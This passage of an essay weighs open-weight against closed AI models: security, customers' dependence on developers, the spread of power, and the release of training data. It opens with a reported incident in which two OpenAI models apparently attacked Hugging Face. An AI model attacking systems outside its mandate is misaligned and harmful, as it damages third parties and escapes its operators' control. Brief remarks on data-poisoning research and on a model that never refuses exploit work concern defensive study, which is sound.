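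Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its own models had carried out the attack, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). A Chinese open-weight model had thus helped to investigate an attack by an American company's closed models. The case supports the letter's claim that closed models are not safe by default.

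Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". But a company that hosts a closed model could approve security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, although this would help only teams that had applied beforehand. Hugging Face said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack, which is harder for a small clinic than for an AI company.

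CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop working attacks when nobody stated a malicious purpose. That property made the model useful to Hugging Face, but it also makes it useful to attackers. Whether equal access favours defenders probably depends on the field. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, and everyone who installs the fix is protected. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence about computer security, but it is not evidence about pandemics.

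The claim that open weights make customers less dependent on a model's developer is easier to establish. When Anthropic switched off two Claude models in June 2026, its customers lost them at once. A company that had downloaded DeepSeek-V4 could have kept using it whatever DeepSeek or either government decided. Open weights also offer some protection against price rises. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices in August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Customers who objected could look for another company that hosts the same model, or host it themselves.

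Hosting a model takes money and skill, though. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 12% reported no major challenges. Half used both open and closed models, which gives them a fallback and means they don't have to rely on their own servers for everything.

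A saved copy also doesn't improve on its own. If DeepSeek stopped publishing models, users could fine-tune V4 for years but would still need someone to train its successor. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. A company that leaves an American supplier for one of these Chinese models can keep the model it has, but may come to depend on a Chinese developer for the next one.

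### The spread of power

If anyone can run a good model, no single company can decide who may use AI, what it costs or what it will discuss. Artzi thinks a variety of models might also keep everyone from falling into one way of thinking. The market seems to respond to open weights. In August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received more requests through OpenRouter than any other developer for 51 weeks. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, however.

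David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West gave the main argument against this hope in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and extend. But they argue that the large companies' power comes mostly from computing power, data, skilled labour, the software that developers use to build models, and access to customers, none of which an open release distributes. An open release can even strengthen a company's position, because outsiders improve and build on its technology at no cost to the company, which can then absorb the results. Companies can also use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

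Nvidia's part in the 2026 letter fits this analysis. A thousand companies running open models on Nvidia's processors would have more control over their models but not over the supply of processors. Training costs are a similar obstacle, since a start-up can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro for free but would need millions of dollars to train a comparable model.

Even if Widder and colleagues are right, open weights take away much of a developer's power over the people who use its current model. That power comes from being able to raise the price, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. Power over which models will exist next year depends far more on money and processors, although smaller models need much less of both. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with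 a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

Some people think open models could spread power so widely that no one would pay for new ones. OpenAI's Dean Ball warned that a world dominated by open-weight models might end in "full AI communism", with AI as a public good instead of a product. In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor (2026) replies that commercial software, including the leading AI models, has always been built on open source programs.

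That reply is a fair account of the past, but Artzi points out that open source programmers mostly contribute their own time, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. The problem is worse if open models depend on closed ones. A White House official accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, and if developers often do this, closed companies are paying part of their open competitors' costs. People dispute how common or effective the practice is. Public money could cover the costs, as it did for Apertus, but so far the models governments have paid for are well behind the best.

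Another question is who receives the power that does spread. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that free software set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. In the early decades of computing, users were often developers. Research laboratories wrote much of the software for the machines they bought, so source code was directly useful to them. Most users now can't program, and Kelkar thinks people who want an alternative to the big AI laboratories must decide whom they want to free.

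At present, developers and organisations with technical staff seem to benefit most from open weights. A start-up can fine-tune Qwen and sell the result through a website. Its customers can't inspect or change the copy on the start-up's server, so they are in much the same position as ChatGPT's users, except that they may have more companies to choose from. That competition has some value, but it doesn't give them the control over their own computing that the FSF has in mind. A person who runs a small model on a laptop comes closer to having that control. When a model is used to make decisions about people, such as job applicants, they may get nothing from the release unless someone examines the model on their behalf.

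### Would releasing everything be safer?

If a developer has already decided to publish a model's weights, would it be safer to publish the training data and code too, as the FSF wants?

Openness could reduce risk by letting researchers trace faults to their causes. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that without the withheld materials, users may be unable to fully audit or secure a system. Souly and colleagues, for example, could not afford to train a large model from scratch for every variation of their experiment. They instead resumed the training of Pythia from its halfway point, which was possible because EleutherAI had published the code, the partly trained weights and the internal state of the training program. Defenders, including companies with closed models, can use the findings.

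Full release would also let people repair a model more thoroughly than they can by fine-tuning, and let another group take over the model if its developer lost interest or became untrustworthy.

However, releasing training data and code makes it easier to undo a filter on that data by adding the missing documents and retraining. It also helps other people build new models, and some of those people will be less careful than the original developer. This added risk is hard to measure because developers such as DeepSeek already describe many of their methods in technical reports. An attacker who knows exactly which websites a developer uses and how it filters them can also better plan how to tamper with its next model.

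The data may also be harmful in itself. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. They could find the links because the list was public, but anyone else could have obtained them too. The group that compiled the list withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. If a company had kept the list secret, fewer people could have misused it, but the images might still be in use as training data.

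Whether releasing the training data along with the weights reduces risk depends on the model. If the weights already contain the dangerous knowledge that the data could teach, publishing the data helps auditors a great deal and gives attackers little they lack. Full openness is probably safer than open weights alone for small and medium-sized models of this kind, which universities can afford to retrain, but probably riskier for a very capable model that is safe only because its developer filtered the data.

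A developer might get some of the benefit with less risk by letting approved auditors search the training data without copying it. The Free Software Foundation would still call the model nonfree. The auditors could trace a tampered document to its source, but only the developer could retrain the model without that document.
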